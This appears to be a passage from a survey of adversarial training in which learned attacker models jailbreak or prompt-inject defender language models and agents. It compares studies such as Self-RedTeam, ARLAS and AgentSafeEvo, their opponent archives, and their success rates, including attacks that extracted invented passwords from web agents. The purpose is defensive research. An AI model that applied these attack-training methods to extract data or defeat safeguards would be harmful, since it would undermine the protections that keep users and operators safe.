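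In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that variety matters for defenders as well. They compared two methods of training an attacker. One attacker succeeded in 69% of its attempts during training and the other in only 33%. They then trained a defender on each attacker's successful attacks and tested both defenders against three unseen kinds of attack. Against the strongest, the defender trained on the more successful attacker's output failed 47.5% of the time and the other 27.5%. Both attackers had kept rewording a few strategies, so the defenders learned nothing new from many of the successful attacks.

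In their own method, He and colleagues break past attacks down into reusable components. The attacker earns extra reward when the components it has already found can't explain a successful attack. The algorithm uses stored attacks only to identify strategies that are no longer new, whereas the members of a hall of fame serve as opponents or tests for new candidates.

### Training against the current partner

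Several methods train the attacker and the defender only against each other's current versions. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, which uses a single model for both roles. The model receives a harmful or harmless request, writes a disguised version, and then responds to that version as the defender. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, which discourages the defender from refusing everything.

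Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt. They treat the game as zero-sum and assume that a harmful response scores below zero and a plain refusal scores zero. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. Suppose it responded harmfully to some prompt. The attacker could then send that prompt every time and bring the defender's average score below zero. The attacker would gain by deviating, so the strategies would not be an equilibrium.

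But the theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and plain self-play can cycle without reaching one. The theorem also defines safety by the judge's scores, so an unsafe response counts as safe if the judge scores it as safe.

Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more diverse, measured by similarity in meaning, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Continual changes in the defender can therefore keep an attacker's strategies varied without an archive. But when Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues trained separate attackers and defenders in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (June 2026), the attacks became less diverse over time. Two remedies that encourage more varied wording did not solve the problem, because the attacker kept its main strategy.

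Their algorithm trains one model for ten steps while the other is frozen, then switches. *MAGIC* (2026) describes a similar scheme of alternating updates. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' runs, the two sides' rewards rose and fell before settling after about 500 steps. The trained defenders resisted most attacks in standard tests, but still gave harmful answers to about a quarter of the prompts in one collection of jailbreaks from outside their training. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the narrow range of training attacks caused these failures.

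Neither study reports a direct test of forgetting. Both mainly test finished models on fixed benchmarks, which can show whether a defender resists known attacks but not whether it has lost a defence it learned earlier in training. A cross-play matrix would show such a loss. Steady rewards at the end of a run don't rule out forgetting, because an attacker that has stopped using an old strategy no longer tests the defence against it.

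### A hall of fame for attackers

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) use an archive specifically to prevent cyclic learning, and credit the idea to Rosin and Belew. In their method, ARLAS, an agent performs tasks on web pages while an attacker tries to obtain invented private information from it, such as a password. In each episode, the agent trains against an attacker drawn uniformly from all the attacker's checkpoints so far. The attacker trains only against the latest agent, so it has to find new weaknesses instead of relying on attacks that work only on outdated agents. AlphaStar's main exploiters had a similar purpose.

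Wang, Li and colleagues call the game zero-sum, but both sides lose a point when the agent fails its task without leaking anything. The convergence results for fictitious play in zero-sum games therefore don't strictly apply. Uniform sampling also dilutes training against the newest attacker, which the agent faces in only about 7% of its episodes when the archive holds 15 attackers.

Before reinforcement learning, both models imitated successful examples produced by larger models. The table shows how often attackers from each stage obtained private information from agents at each stage, averaged over three runs with Gemma 3 12B.

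| Attacker | Untrained agent | After imitation | Iteration 5 | Iteration 10 | Iteration 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2% | 6% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| After imitation | 16% | 22% | 16% | 13% | 11% |
| Iteration 5 | 29% | 30% | 24% | 19% | 19% |
| Iteration 10 | 44% | 45% | 41% | 31% | 25% |
| Iteration 15 | 55% | 53% | 45% | 42% | 37% |

Agents seemed to get worse against attackers from the same stage, leaking information 2% of the time at first and 37% at the end. But from the imitation stage onward, the leak rate against any given attacker never rose as the agents trained, so there is no sign that they forgot how to resist earlier attackers between these stages.

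The results with a second model, Qwen3 14B, were less clear. This model was already hard to attack before training. The agent from iteration 15 leaked information to the latest attacker 17% of the time, compared with 12% for the untrained agent. The attacker had trained against the newest agents, so it may have learned to exploit weaknesses that the untrained agent didn't have.

### What the archive of attackers changed

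Wang, Li and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 without the archive, so the agent trained against only the latest attacker. They then tested both agents against four attackers, including one from SPAG, an earlier method that trains only against the latest opponent.

| Source of attacker | Agent trained without archive | Agent trained with archive |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3% | 3% |
| SPAG | 6% | 6% |
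| Run without archive | 10% | 6% |
| Run with archive | 41% | 34% |
| Average | 15% | 12% |

The archive made no difference against the first two attackers, and the improvement in the average comes entirely from the last two. On AgentDojo, a separate set of tasks and attacks, the agent trained with the archive failed 5.4% of the time and the one trained without it 6.6%. SPAG's agent, also trained without an archive, failed 5.4% of the time too, so Wang, Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that training against many attackers is critical for robustness.

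The archive seems to have had a much larger effect on the attacker. The final attacker succeeded against the untrained agent 55% of the time if the agent it trained against had used the archive, and 11% of the time if that agent had not. Both attackers had trained only against the latest agent. Perhaps the archive keeps the agent from forgetting old defences, so its attacker has to find better attacks instead of reusing old ones. Wang, Li and colleagues don't test this explanation.

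They also don't report a stage-by-stage matrix for the run without the archive. Such a matrix would show whether that agent forgot how to resist earlier attackers. The experiment therefore shows that the archive improved some of the final results, but not that it did so by preventing cycles.

### Past opponents for both sides

Zhang and colleagues keep archives of both attackers and defenders, and train each side against the other's current and past models. In an episode with a past opponent, only the current model learns. Mixing current and past opponents avoids some of the dilution in ARLAS and resembles the mixture that worked best for AlphaStar.

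The defenders were trained from Qwen3.5-9B and tested on 1,187 tasks against an attacker that adapts to what the defender does. The last column shows how often the defender finished its task without the attack succeeding.

| Defender's training | Attack success | Safe task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Current attacker, no past opponents | 28.1% | 52.9% |
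| Current and past opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| Current and past opponents, then demonstrations | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Adding past opponents raised safe completion by about two percentage points. Replacing fixed attacks with a learning attacker had raised it by about six, and demonstrations later added more than twenty. Each figure is an average over three rounds of testing with the same trained weights, so it doesn't measure variation between training runs, which could account for a difference of two points.

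In another comparison, with one test run per version, safe completion was 51.7% without past opponents, 52.2% and 52.7% when only one side trained against them, and 54.1% when both did. Zhang and colleagues kept the total share of episodes with past opponents the same in the three versions that used them. The two-sided version also produced the strongest attacker, which succeeded against the untrained defender in 66% of the episodes in which it could attack, compared with 58% and 63% for the attackers from the one-sided versions. The order of these results fits the idea that both sides benefit from an archive, but the differences between the defenders are small.

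The stored attackers were also useful after reinforcement learning had finished. Zhang and colleagues used them to attack two stronger language models, kept examples in which these models stayed safe and finished the task, and trained the defender to imitate those examples. With the same starting defender and the same number of examples, using these attackers instead of fixed attacks raised safe completion from 65.0% to 75.4%. This shows that trained attackers help produce good examples, but showing that the older ones added anything would require a comparison with only the latest attacker.

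Zhang and colleagues replayed four stored attackers against the finished defender, giving each attacker two attempts per task. The share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded rose from 0.25% after one attempt to 4.97% after eight. They also froze the defender and trained an attacker further against it, as researchers had done in Go. This attacker's success rate peaked at 0.59%, whereas the Go attackers still won most of their games. But as in Go, one attacker's failure is only weak evidence that a defender is safe.

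### When the defender is too strong

This is disengagement, and with language models the defender usually gets ahead. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that if neither side had prior training in the game, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering good ones. They therefore trained the attacker alone first. Without this head start, the finished defender was less safe on all four safety benchmarks. On the benchmark with the largest gap, harmful answers rose from 22% to 32% on average, although the three runs without the head start varied widely.

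Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, calculate how often an attacker gets a useful signal. If each attack succeeds with probability *s*, a group of *K* attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)ᴷ − *s*ᴷ

The chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 99% if half of attacks succeed, 8% if one in a hundred does, and 0.8% if one in a thousand does. If no attack ever succeeds, training can't start.

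Their solution is to train the attacker against a sequence of increasingly robust defenders. Before moving to the next defender, they check that the attacker already has some success against it. They start with a small 4-billion-parameter model and aim at two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra. The table shows the share of test cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

| Defenders in training | Success against Luna | Success against Terra |
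|---|---|---|
| Only the model being tested | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 1.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 87.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | not reported | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

Starting with a weak opponent was not enough, because the next one could still be too hard to attack. Another method, which trains against a weak model and the final target at the same time, also scored zero. It uses a different learning algorithm, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result suggests that adding a few very weak opponents to a pool may not prevent disengagement. A defender's own snapshots could provide opponents of intermediate strength, if its robustness improved gradually.

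The attacker also improved against Luna, from 87.5% to 93.8%, after it had moved on to Terra and no longer trained against Luna, so it showed no forgetting in this case. The two models are closely related and Terra is the more robust, so skills that work against Terra may largely carry over to Luna. When skills carry over in this way, an archive has little forgetting to prevent.

After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks generated by GPT-Red, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on it succeeded in a test based on a public red-teaming competition. But a much smaller attacker that Yin and colleagues trained directly against versions of GPT-5.6 often succeeded. The two studies used different test tasks and may have used different versions of the model, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the results resemble those in Go, where resistance to the attackers used in training was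 a poor predictor of resistance to a new one.

Another remedy gives more weight to tasks that the defender sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) scores each attempt from −2 to +2 for safety and usefulness. The attacker's reward for a task is the defender's average score with the sign reversed. A task on which the defender always scores −2 therefore earns the attacker the highest reward but teaches the defender nothing. The algorithm gives more weight to tasks on which the defender's scores have a higher standard deviation. AlphaStar's *x*(1 − *x*) rule similarly favours evenly matched opponents.

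However, the weight changes only the size of an update, not its direction. Suppose the attacker writes one task on which the defender always scores −2 and another on which it scores +2 half the time and −2 the other half. The attacker's rewards are 2 and 0, which GRPO converts to +1 and −1. With the weighting at half its maximum strength, these become +0.5 and −1.5. Training now pushes the attacker less strongly toward the first task, but more strongly away from the second, which the defender could learn from. Wang, Wen and colleagues compare their full method with a frozen attacker, but they train only against the current partner and don't test a version with past opponents.

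### A proposal to evolve attackers and guardrails

In the position paper *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (November 2026), Raj and Deb propose returning to evolving populations. They adapt a method for optimising strategies in war games. One population would consist of jailbreak strategies and the other of guardrails, such as system prompts, classifiers and refusal rules. Every jailbreak strategy would face every guardrail, and the populations would take turns evolving. Raj and Deb report no experiments with language models.

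Each side would have more than one goal. An attack should succeed and be hard to detect, and a guardrail should block harmful answers without refusing harmless requests. The algorithm would keep a Pareto-optimal set of candidates on each side, using these goals as the objectives, whereas de Jong's archives treat each opponent as a separate objective. It would combine a candidate's results against all its opponents, so a guardrail that is the only one to stop a rare attack would get no special protection.

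Raj and Deb also suggest measuring how much competition reduces each side's performance. For example, if an attacker succeeded 90% of the time against an unprotected model but only 30% against the evolved guardrails, the reduction would be 60 percentage points.

The proposal includes no archive and scores candidates only against the current opposing population. Raj and Deb argue that combining results across a whole population prevents overfitting to a single rival. That may be true, but both populations could still abandon a strategy and later return to it. Simione and Nolfi's plain coevolution made no lasting progress, even though its robots also met every current opponent.

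The method could also take a lot of compute. With 100 candidates on each side, every generation would require 10,000 conversations with a language model. Raj and Deb suggest testing against a sample of opponents or predicting results with a model that needs less compute. A sample could include past opponents without adding conversations. Past opponents would be easy to store, since many candidates are short texts.
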